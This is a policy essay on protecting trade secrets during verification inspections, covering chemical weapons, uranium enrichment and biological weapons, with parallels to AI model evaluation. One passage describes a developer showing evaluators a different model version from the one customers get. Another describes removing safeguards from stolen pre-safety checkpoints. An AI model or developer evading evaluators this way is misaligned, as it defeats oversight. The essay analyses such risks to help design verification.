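# Commercial confidentiality in verification regimes, from weapons treaties to AI

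## What companies want to hide and what inspectors need to know

A verification regime is a set of rules and institutions for checking that states or companies keep their promises or obey the law. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the 1993 treaty banning those weapons, visit chemical plants to confirm that nobody is making nerve agent. Drug regulators study how a manufacturer makes a medicine before approving it for sale, and bank examiners read loan files. Governments and AI companies are now building comparable checks for artificial intelligence. Outside evaluators test powerful models, and under some proposals, inspectors would also examine how companies trained them.

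An inspector, whether a treaty body, a regulator or an outside evaluator, has to look at things that a company or state values largely because competitors have not seen them. Chemical makers objected to the Chemical Weapons Convention for this reason before it came into force, and AI developers now raise the same objection to inspection.

### Trade secrets and confidential business information

A trade secret is ordinarily a commercially valuable formula, process, device or plan. *Protection of Proprietary Information* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) gives the recipe for Coca-Cola and the structure of a new pesticide as examples. Many industrial secrets are more mundane. A chemical company's whole advantage may come from the order in which it feeds ingredients into a reactor, or from a small change of pressure at one step.

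US federal law protects information as a trade secret only if it meets two conditions, set out in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and independent discovery, so the owner of a trade secret, unlike the owner of a patent, cannot stop a rival who worked out the same idea alone. The owner has a remedy only against theft or breach of trust.

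The reasonable-measures condition gives companies a legal as well as a commercial reason to be wary of inspectors. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone may request US government records, cites an appeals court ruling that documents stop being secret once their owner lets the government release them to the public. A company that shows its process to an inspector has legally kept its secret if the inspector is bound to silence, but its claim to secrecy is much weaker if the inspector is free to talk.

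Confidential business information is anything a company keeps secret because rivals would gain from it, including costs, customer lists and production schedules. Trade secrets are the legally protected core of this category, and what counts as one depends on the law in question. For records requests, a federal court in Washington has since 1983 limited trade secrets to information directly tied to making a product. It later ruled that facts about what features an airbag has and how it performs are not trade secrets. Companies can still ask the government to withhold such facts as confidential commercial information.

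The United States defines confidential information very broadly for chemical weapons inspections. BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the current rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers any chemical structure, any plant design or operating method, and any result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant produces. Inspectors come to check those types and quantities, so the label "confidential" cannot determine what they may see. Under the same rules, the government team that escorts the inspectors may cover confidential items or remove them from view if it judges them unrelated to the inspection's purpose or unnecessary for it. This gives the host government considerable influence over what inspectors see.

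### Four ways out

Once an inspector has seen a secret, it can reach the inspector's government or employer, a rival company, the public, or a thief who breaks into the inspector's files.

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for banned weapons, and the United States was later accused of using the inspections as cover for spying. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found that officials and diplomats doubted the inspection system would survive these reports. Two months later, The Washington Post described an American eavesdropping operation. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the operation ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information unrelated to its mandate. US spokesmen declined to comment directly. Companies have a similar worry about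 inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that where a state owns its chemical industry, an inspector with ties to that state might pass plant data to the national firm.

An American trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested how much a rival could learn from one visit. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and had orders to collect whatever proprietary information he could. He spent two and a half days looking around and auditing records, and learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, since he had no inspection duties and his escorts watched him less closely than the rest of the team. It also thought a real spy would find it easier to bribe an employee. By 1993, the International Atomic Energy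 Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, had never received a complaint from a member country or plant operator about a compromised trade secret.

The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that inspectors haven't stolen secrets, because the first sign of a theft is often a cheap copy on the market, with nothing to connect it to a particular inspector. An official can also profit from a secret without passing it to a rival. The Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading* describes a chemist at the US drug regulator who traded on non-public information from his job and had to forfeit $3.7 million.

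Company secrets can reach competitors through inspection reports and public records requests. Foreigners have the same right as Americans to request US records, and some analysts have alleged that foreign corporations systematically file such requests through American law firms and consultancies. Exemptions exist to protect company secrets, but they depend on officials applying them correctly. In a 1993 case, a court had to stop a requester from disclosing a secret chemical formula that an agency had released to him by mistake. A study for the American chemical manufacturers' association suggested that a trained engineer could also reconstruct a company's process by combining pieces of information that individually deserve no protection.

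Outsiders can also steal a company's secrets from an inspector without the inspector's help. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, and accessed documents from the application for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. The Independent reported that, according to BioNTech, nobody had breached either company's own systems. EMA later confirmed that some companies' documents on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines had appeared online.

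The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises US national banks, told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information on the financial condition of the institutions it examines. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that the hackers had watched more than 100 accounts for over a year, and that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by pausing electronic information sharing with the agency. OCC examiners kept their access inside the banks, but the episode shows that a regulator can lose some of its evidence if it doesn't keep companies' data secure.

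No single precaution covers all of this. The treaty's rules on secrecy, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, forbid inspectors to pass what they learn to any state, organisation or person outside the treaty body's secretariat, and staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. These rules restrain inspectors who fear punishment, but they don't stop someone from hacking the mail server. The annex also allows sensitive plans and photographs to stay locked up at the plant, where hackers can't reach them, but inspectors who have seen them can still remember what they contain.

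### Correctness, completeness and authenticity

An inspector is usually trying to establish one of three specific things, though companies sometimes argue as if the inspector's curiosity were the problem. It helps to know which of the three the inspector is trying to establish.

Correctness means that the statements in a declaration are true. At a chemical plant, the classic check is a materials balance, which compares the raw material the plant consumed with the product it made and shipped. Suppose a plant declares 100 tonnes of product and its records show 150 tonnes of feedstock used. If each tonne of product needs 1.5 tonnes of feedstock, all the feedstock is accounted for. If the company has a better process that needs only 1.2 tonnes, the declared output accounts for 120 tonnes, and the other 30 could have made 25 tonnes of something undeclared. The check therefore depends on knowing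 the yield, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered yields to be among the figures that plant officials should not have to reveal. An inspector can settle for a rough balance but may miss a small diversion.

Completeness, meaning that the declaration leaves nothing out, is much harder to reconcile with secrecy. A company can keep separate books for the chemicals the treaty covers and show inspectors only those. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended considering this, but acknowledged in a footnote that some teams might insist on seeing all the production records to make sure the separate set was accurate. That demand would be reasonable, because inspectors can't confirm that the other records contain nothing relevant without some way of checking them. Yet the same assessment expected inspectors to refrain from "fishing expeditions".

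Authenticity means that the object in front of the inspector is the real one. This is often in doubt for software, though seldom for a reactor bolted to a factory floor. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that an AI developer could give evaluators one version of a model and customers another, with each version performing well for its own audience. They suggest giving every version a unique identifier, which could be an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about the model's design. An identifier helps only if the developer cannot attach it to a different model.

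The same three questions apply to AI. A developer might correctly declare the computing power used for one training run but leave out a second run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power, the origin of training data and compliance with safety-testing procedures. It offers far less hope of verifying the inner workings of models, which even their developers do not understand well.

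### Weights, training records and checkpoints

Current AI models consist mainly of their weights, the very long lists of numbers that determine how they turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts its weights as it works through an enormous collection of data. Training leaves records, including the data, code, settings, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through.

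Training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and the product is a file of weights. A competitor who steals a chemical recipe still has to build a plant, find suppliers and acquire the know-how that was never written down. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it with chips and perhaps some software, without paying for the training. The owner still has the original file and may not notice the theft. Some developers choose to publish their weights, so this argument applies only to those who sell access and keep the weights private. Outside evaluators usually cannot obtain those private weights.

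Training records are closer to the traditional trade secret. They contain methods, and a better method lets a rival reach the same performance with less computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Checkpoints belong to both categories, because they show how training went and a late one may also be a working model. An inspector who asks for a full set is asking for many copies of what the company most wants to protect, at different stages of training.

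The weights are a security risk as well as an asset. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a weapon, and a checkpoint saved before that training lacks the refusals. Someone with a stolen copy can run it without the developer's monitoring and try to remove any safeguards it has. AI companies fear leaks through evaluators, so a company that refuses to give an inspector its weights may be sincerely concerned about security. But secrecy has other uses. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer may keep its training data private to defend itself against copyright claims or accusations that it mishandled personal data. One refusal can serve both purposes, and the people making it may not be clear about their own motives.

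### Accommodation and surrender

Bucknall and colleagues define P as everything the company wants to keep from the evaluator, and R as everything the evaluator requires from the company. A privacy problem exists only where P and R overlap. The company can withhold anything outside the overlap without hindering the inspection. Evaluators have secrets too, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. When each side requires something the other wants to hide, the problem is mutual.

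The overlap between what companies want to hide and what inspectors need to know can be reduced, because what inspectors need depends on the question they ask. For example, an inspector can ask whether a pipe contains any chemical on the treaty's list, which requires only a yes or no, instead of asking what is in the pipe, which requires the recipe.

The chemical weapons treaty sets the right limit on secrecy. Under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, a state may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. A verification regime can accommodate an inspected party's secrets as long as inspectors can still reach their finding, but it gives up verification if it accepts a secrecy claim that removes the evidence they need or ends their power to inspect.

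Suppose a pesticide maker has a new catalyst in a reactor, and inspectors want to know whether the reactor contains nerve agent. The company covers the control panel with a sheet, then lets the inspectors take a sample and test it on site with an instrument that displays only whether a listed chemical is present. This accommodation gives the inspectors their answer without revealing anything about the catalyst.

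Suppose a law forbids training AI models on stolen medical records, and a regulator asks a developer which datasets it used. The developer replies that the list is a trade secret and sends a signed statement that it has obeyed the law. If the regulator then closes the case, it has given up on verification, even if the statement is true, because it had no way to find out if the statement was false.

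The same confidentiality measure can allow an inspector to make one finding and prevent another. If a chemical company opens its records on listed chemicals but withholds the rest, the inspector can check that its declaration is correct, but not that it is complete, unless the company offers other evidence about the withheld records.

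## Managed access at chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants

Most inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are routine visits to ordinary factories. During the treaty's negotiation, Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991) described a widespread view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Negotiators responded with managed access, a form of on-site inspection in which the host may cover or withhold sensitive items but must offer another way to show compliance.

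Earlier treaties on military hardware used versions of this bargain. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the inspected side could keep an object covered if it showed that the object was not one of the banned missiles, for example by lifting part of the cover or by measuring and weighing the object in front of the inspectors. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let escorts deny access to any container less than two metres long, wide or high, which is too small for a tank. Chemical inspectors can't rely on a size limit because a jar can hold a dangerous quantity of nerve agent.

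### A routine inspection from declaration to report

Inspections start from annual declarations, in which companies report which of the treaty's chemicals they make, use or trade, and how much. The treaty lists these chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosphorus trichloride, which is used to make both insecticides and sarin. Large producers of many other organic chemicals must also declare their plants. Companies can be less precise about the less dangerous chemicals. A Schedule 3 plant declares its production as a range, so a competitor who saw the declaration would not learn the exact output.

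Companies get little notice of an inspection. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 advice to American companies, lists notice periods of 24 hours for Schedule 1 facilities, 48 hours for Schedule 2 and 120 hours for Schedule 3. A company has to use this time to decide what it wants to hide. According to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the US government treats information as confidential only if the company has identified it as such. If the company asks, BIS will send a team to help before the inspectors arrive. A company can refuse consent to the inspection, in which case BIS seeks a warrant.

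When the inspectors arrive, company staff brief them for up to three hours on the site, its activities and its safety rules. Staff can use the briefing to point out sensitive areas and propose a way of checking the declaration that avoids them. Some sites also have a facility agreement between the state and the OPCW, which settles most arguments before an inspection begins. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the agreement must specify which areas inspectors may enter, how they take samples, which records they see and where confidential papers stay.

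The tour usually begins with a drive around the whole site, followed by a walk through the declared plant. Inspectors may follow the process lines from the feedstock tanks to the waste treatment area and look at the outside of reaction vessels. The company may cover equipment, log off computers, limit how many inspectors enter a room, or plan a route that avoids what it wants to hide. Inspectors can still see much of what they need. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists possible signs of Schedule 1 production, including blast protection, decontamination equipment, emergency shelters and a clinic ready to treat nerve agent exposure. None of these reveals how the plant makes its product. Each is weak evidence on its own, because many ordinary American plants have alarms, guards and decontamination showers for good reasons, which the company then has to explain.

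Records contain more of a plant's confidential information. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors ask for a material balance covering the current year and the three years before it. For production, the opening inventory plus the amount produced should equal the amount transferred plus the closing inventory. A plant that started the year with 20 tonnes, made 100 and shipped 90 should have 30 left. Inspectors then check the totals against batch records they select.

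This calculation protects the recipe better than a comparison of feedstock with product, because it requires no information about yields. It also makes cheating easier. If a company makes ten extra tonnes, keeps them out of its books and removes them from the site, the figures still balance. Inspectors would have to find the discrepancy elsewhere, perhaps in production logs or records of feedstock deliveries, which are the documents a company most wants to redact.

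Companies can black out unrelated entries in their records, and papers stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise. To show that it has no Schedule 1 chemicals, a company can search its database for their registry numbers in front of the inspectors. The inspectors don't need to see the full inventory for this, but the search cannot find a chemical that nobody entered in the database.

Sampling is the strongest check on false records, but companies fear it because it can also reveal proprietary ingredients. The standard laboratory instrument, a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, separates a mixture and produces a characteristic pattern for each compound in it. "Blinding" software solves much of this problem by comparing the patterns with a library of treaty chemicals and displaying only the matches. But OPCW teams had taken samples at industrial sites only twice worldwide by February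 2006, both times at the inspected state's request, according to BIS's five-year review, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The OPCW has since begun sampling regularly, though at a small share of sites.

At the end of the visit, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings, and the government escorts and the company check them for mistakes. The report contains no pass or fail grade, and the confidentiality annex limits it to facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the OPCW must rewrite the report in a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone but the inspected state.

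### Who may read what the inspectors learned

The confidentiality annex also governs information after the inspectors leave. The OPCW (2017) policy that implements it distinguishes information the organisation needs for its work from unrelated information that the host shows inspectors or that they see by accident. Inspectors may not record what they see by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. The policy also recognises that a host may refuse to show unrelated information.

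Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it designates it as confidential, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that a leak would cause damage. It is then labelled "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". The state has the final say on the level, as the OPCW (2008) handbook on declarations explains. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*, the United States labels all facility information in its declarations "protected", and business secrets that it shows to inspectors "protected" or "highly protected". A label determines who may read a document and how they must store it, but doesn't excuse a state from producing it. The OPCW's policy also forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

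This allows a lot of secrecy without weakening verification much, because the label takes effect after the inspector has seen the evidence. But the OPCW routinely gives its member states one another's declarations, so a company's data can reach a foreign government without any breach. If an employee leaks a secret, the director-general must investigate and can discipline the employee or waive their immunity from prosecution. However, the annex exempts the organisation itself from liability, and FindLaw's advisory warned that a company would find it hard to recover its losses.

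Company secrets can also be disclosed within the United States. The law exempts them from public records requests unless officials decide that disclosure is in the national interest. But it requires the government to give them to congressional committees that ask in writing, and to other federal agencies enforcing any law, so information a company showed to weapons inspectors may lawfully reach its environmental regulator.

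### The first American companies to host inspectors

Inspectors first visited American companies in May 2000. That September, *Arms Control* (Brock, 2000), a report to Congress by its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), covered the first seven companies inspected. Congress was interested because drug companies feared similar visits under a proposed agreement on biological weapons.

The companies used simple methods to protect confidential information. One moved barrels of chemicals out of the production area to a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter, because the chemicals' names could have revealed business secrets. Another covered the sections of pipe that showed which chemicals ran through them, and a third covered its procedures manuals. One company made sure that every screen in its control room displayed something harmless before the inspectors entered. Others wrote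 summary sheets of production data because the raw figures would have revealed too much. Government escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout, and an FBI official was on site to guard against spying.

Company officials believed they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors, and none reported bad publicity. They said an inspection cost between $6,000 and $107,000, but GAO could not audit these figures, and the companies had counted different things. One included the cost of briefing executives at headquarters, and another the business it lost by suspending operations for safety reasons.

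The testimony is good evidence that companies think managed access can protect them, but much weaker evidence that the inspections worked. Congress had asked about secrets, publicity and costs, so GAO interviewed the companies and did not investigate whether the inspectors could have caught a violation. The company that moved its barrels to a storeroom said they had nothing to do with the inspection. It was probably right, but a company hiding a banned chemical would have done the same. The testimony does not mention any substitute evidence about the barrels' contents. Analyzing a sample from each barrel with blinding software would have supplied it.

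The summary sheets are easier to defend because inspectors can check them against a few of the underlying batch records. The company reveals a few batches instead of hundreds, and it has to keep all the records accurate because it doesn't know in advance which ones the inspectors will pick.

BIS had hosted 67 inspections by the time of its 2006 review. The average cost to a company was about $24,000, less than half of what the bureau had predicted in 1999. Bureau staff had disagreed with inspectors during the first eighteen months over how much access the treaty required. They resolved these disputes by giving inspectors a fuller tour at the start and by defining more clearly the boundary between a declared plant and the rest of a chemical complex. The OPCW's teams also got better at explaining why they wanted to see something.

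BIS also said that a company may protect even information that is relevant to the inspection, provided it can satisfy the inspectors in another way. This rule is sound if the inspectors decide whether the alternative is good enough, but in the United States the government's host team decides which areas they may enter. BIS reported that it had fully demonstrated American compliance at every site, but as the host it is not a neutral judge of whether the inspectors saw enough.

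### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections check declared plants. A government that suspects a secret programme can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* page, sets out the rules. These rules had to cover military bases and weapons laboratories as well as factories, so they contain the most developed form of managed access.

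The OPCW's governing council can block an inspection request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can take up to 108 hours to let them in. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, according to another BIS bulletin, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

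Four and a half days gives the host time to clean up, so within 12 hours of the team's landing it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can examine departing vehicles, subject to managed access, and take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or their private cars. Somebody could therefore drive out with a flask, but removing a production line and every trace of its waste would be much harder.

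The host negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see inside the perimeter. It may clear sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment and displays, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether chemicals from the three schedules, or their breakdown products, are present. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

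The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and a weapons programme occupies one of them. Inspectors who choose five have a 25% chance of entering it. If the programme is spread over three buildings, the chance of entering at least one of those rises to about 60%. That risk may deter a government that fears exposure, but inspectors who find nothing can't conclude that the site has no weapons programme. The method also fails if the host can move the evidence after hearing which buildings the inspectors want.

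A host that uses these protections must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed off has no connection with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also take measures to protect national security, but it may not use national security or its constitutional rules to hide a violation.

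A host that must make "every reasonable effort" doesn't have to succeed. If it tries honestly and the inspectors still can't tell what is under the shroud, it has arguably met its obligation. The inspectors can at least report what they couldn't determine, and other governments can draw their own conclusions.

Limiting sample analysis to scheduled chemicals can hide a violation, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those on none of the schedules. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) reports Israel's allegation that an Iranian group worked on munitions derived from the opioid fentanyl, which is not scheduled. The restriction is a workable accommodation when inspectors suspect sarin, which is scheduled, but an instrument that displays only scheduled chemicals would not reveal a fentanyl weapon unless the host agreed to widen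 the search. The list of chemicals the instrument may display should therefore be based on the accusation, and the two sides can negotiate it.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules work against a host with something to hide. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. They launched airstrikes instead. Israel bombed an alleged Iranian chemical weapons site in June 2025. It could not have requested an inspection because it has signed the treaty but never ratified it. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) issued another note on its readiness to conduct a challenge inspection. Its members first asked it to maintain that readiness in 2003.

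The problem may be mostly political. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another state, and managed access makes an inconclusive result more likely. Still, more than two decades of well-run routine visits are weak evidence of how an inspection would go when the host is hostile and the stakes are high.

### Two American exceptions

In 1991, Greco noticed that US officials were becoming less willing to accept inspections on request that they could not refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 later gave the President the right to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Act also forbids sending samples taken in the country to foreign laboratories.

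The President's power to refuse an inspection undermines verification. The treaty already lets a host protect national security during an inspection by shrouding equipment, restricting samples and negotiating access room by room, but the host has to provide other evidence in return. A refused inspection produces no evidence. A president might have an excellent reason for refusing, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a bad one, and any other government could claim the same privilege. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so the power has so far damaged the treaty's credibility rather than a particular finding.

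The ban on exporting samples is harder to judge. Inspectors can still analyse a sample on site with their own equipment, and for a plant with nothing to hide, that will often settle the matter. The ban becomes a problem when the result is positive or disputed. The OPCW has a network of independent laboratories for this situation, but a sample that cannot leave the United States can go only to the network's American members. Those are government laboratories, so the accused state would be confirming or refuting the evidence against itself.

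Inspectors could reduce the conflict of interest by, for example, watching the analysis or mixing the real sample with others whose contents only they know, so that the laboratory could not fake a result without risking detection. Safeguards like these might make the ban acceptable as an accommodation. Without them, inspectors can clear an innocent plant but may be unable to prove a violation to anyone who doubts the laboratory.

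### Checking a centrifuge plant from its pipes

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where the secrets were more dangerous. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use around 90%. A centrifuge plant raises the percentage by turning uranium into a gas and spinning it in fast rotors, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each machine raises the percentage only slightly, so pipes carry the gas through a long series of them, called a cascade. The same kinds of machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them and how long the gas circulates.

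The design of a centrifuge rotor is valuable to competitors and to any government that wants nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. Showing the machines to inspectors from dozens of countries could spread the technology that inspections are meant to contain. Secrecy at an enrichment plant therefore helps prevent proliferation as well as protecting the company's commercial interests, which are the main reason for secrecy at a chemical plant.

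The general rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offered some protection. Greco writes that the agency's staff may not disclose industrial secrets, that its standard agreement limits information about facilities to the minimum inspectors need, and that a state must approve the inspectors who visit it. These rules did not settle whether inspectors could enter a cascade hall, the room where the centrifuges run.

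In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, six countries with centrifuge technology studied how to inspect enrichment plants without revealing confidential information. They were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany). The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. The participants considered keeping inspectors out of the cascade halls altogether, but settled on careful measurement outside the halls and occasional short-notice visits inside.

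The measurements work because enrichment sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying them. Suppose 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, enter a plant. The plant produces 12.3 tonnes of fuel enriched to 4%, containing 492 kilograms of uranium-235, and 87.7 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.25%, containing the other 219. Inspectors can check these figures by weighing cylinders and analysing small samples of their contents, without needing to know what the rotors are made of or how fast they spin.

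If the operator secretly removed 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, the outputs would be 3.5% too low. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the accounting behind this check. The operator counts and measures all the nuclear material in a defined area and reports its type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA then compares the reports with its inspectors' own measurements.

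But the sum covers only uranium that the inspectors know about. An operator could bring in an undeclared cylinder, connect it to the cascade and take the product away without affecting the official accounts, or could reconnect the machines to reach a higher enrichment. Visits to the cascade halls are meant to detect both. Inspectors may ask to enter without advance warning, usually between four and twelve times a year, and the operator must admit them within two hours. They follow an agreed route and look for changes in the pipework, such as a new connection or an extra point for adding or removing gas. They can also measure the enrichment of the gas through the wall of a pipe. In the 1990s, the IAEA added swabs of surfaces, which can pick up microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium long after someone has cleaned up.

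Two hours gives an operator time to cover a sensitive part, but probably not to hide a violation by dismantling illicit piping and cleaning the room. The four and a half days allowed in a challenge inspection are more likely to be enough.

The Hexapartite method is good at detecting bomb-grade uranium in a declared plant, but less good at detecting extra reactor-grade uranium made from undeclared feed, because the pipes and the enrichment level would look normal. An operator could connect a cylinder of undeclared feed between visits and later enrich the product further at a hidden site. This became a greater concern as plants grew larger, and the IAEA has since added other measures, including less predictable inspections. Visits to a declared cascade hall still cannot reveal an undeclared plant elsewhere.

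### The Additional Protocol and Brazil's screens

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors might now visit sites with no nuclear material, so the protocol needed its own rule on managed access.

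Under Article 7, a state may ask for special arrangements to protect commercially sensitive information, to stop the spread of weapons-related knowledge, or to meet safety and security requirements. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities at the location. This is stronger than the chemical treaty's "every reasonable effort" because it depends on whether inspectors can still reach their finding, not on how hard the host tried. It matches the accommodation test almost word for word.

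Brazil had not accepted the protocol when it clashed with the IAEA in 2004 over an enrichment plant it was preparing to open at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant used centrifuges that Brazil's navy had developed, and the government refused to remove the panels that hid them from view. Officials said that they were protecting Brazilian technology from industrial espionage, and that the IAEA could verify the plant by measuring the uranium going in and out. Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding a design copied from Urenco. Others worried more that Iran might demand the same treatment.

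Measuring the declared flows would not have been enough, because somebody could add or remove uranium behind the panels. Inspectors had first entered the cascade halls because of the same concern. After months of negotiation and a visit to the plant, the two sides reached a settlement in November 2004. Brazil could keep the centrifuges hidden, but inspectors would see the pipes, valves and connections around them.

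The settlement at Resende kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors examine the pipes that an operator would have to move gas through to misuse the plant. Without seeing the centrifuges, it is harder to estimate independently how much uranium the plant could enrich, or how quickly it could switch to making bomb material. Those estimates are useful, but the IAEA did not need them for its task at Resende, which was to establish that nobody was diverting uranium or secretly enriching it to weapons grade.

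### Drawing a boundary around the secret

The method at Resende applies to more than uranium. Inspectors agree with the host on a boundary around the secret and measure everything that officially crosses it. They also look for unofficial routes across it, at times the host can't predict. If the amounts balance and there are no unofficial routes, the inspectors can rule out many violations without learning what happens inside. Companies tend to offer the measurements and resist the search, as Brazil did, but the measurements are of little use without the search.

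The method works best when the material being tracked cannot be created or destroyed inside the boundary. Uranium meets this condition almost perfectly, but chemicals meet it less well because a chemical reactor turns one substance into another and the yield may be secret.

AI only partly satisfies this condition. Krawec suggests a hardware inventory, a confidential list of all the chips and other equipment in a data centre, as a counterpart to the IAEA's inventories, though she considers it unlikely in the near term because no international body has the power to demand one. Counting chips can reveal that one is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a file of model weights.

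## How managed access failed to save the biological weapons protocol

Germs multiply, so inspectors can't track them the way they track uranium. Someone could take a few anthrax bacteria from a legitimate laboratory and grow a weapon elsewhere, and nothing would be missing from the laboratory's inventory. Tucker (1998) estimated in *Strengthening the BWC* that a militarily effective weapon needs a few kilograms of dried bacteria, which a 50-litre fermentor could produce within weeks. Companies use the same kind of equipment to make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt.

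The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspectors. Many countries thought at the time that germ weapons had little military value, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues. President Nixon had already given up the American arsenal, and no other government admitted to having one. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the council's permanent members can veto an investigation, and as of 1998 it had never ordered one. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme, and Iraq hid its own programme behind apparently commercial activity.

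After the 1991 Gulf War, the treaty's members began to study ways of checking compliance. In 1995 they started negotiating a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would bind only the states that ratified it. In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text that borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### What the draft protocol proposed

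Under Tóth's text, governments would declare each year the sites most useful to someone making germ weapons, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international body would visit some of these sites, chosen at random. If a declaration looked wrong or seemed to leave out a site, the body would first ask about it in writing, then hold a meeting, and finally send a team on a clarification visit. A state that suspected a violation could request a challenge investigation of any facility, declared or not, or of a suspicious disease outbreak.

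The random visits caused much of the argument, although there would have been few of them. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, a paper for a University of Bradford project that followed the talks, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) noted that no country would receive more than seven a year. Each visit would last at most two days and involve at most four visitors. Assuming 2,500 declared facilities worldwide, the paper estimated that 3.6% would receive a visit in any year.

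At that rate, an average site would be visited about once every 28 years, and a site that cheated for ten years would have roughly a 30% chance of being visited in that time. These odds could reassure honest and dishonest companies alike, unless the visitors were very good at spotting signs of cheating.

### The drug companies' case and the scientists' reply

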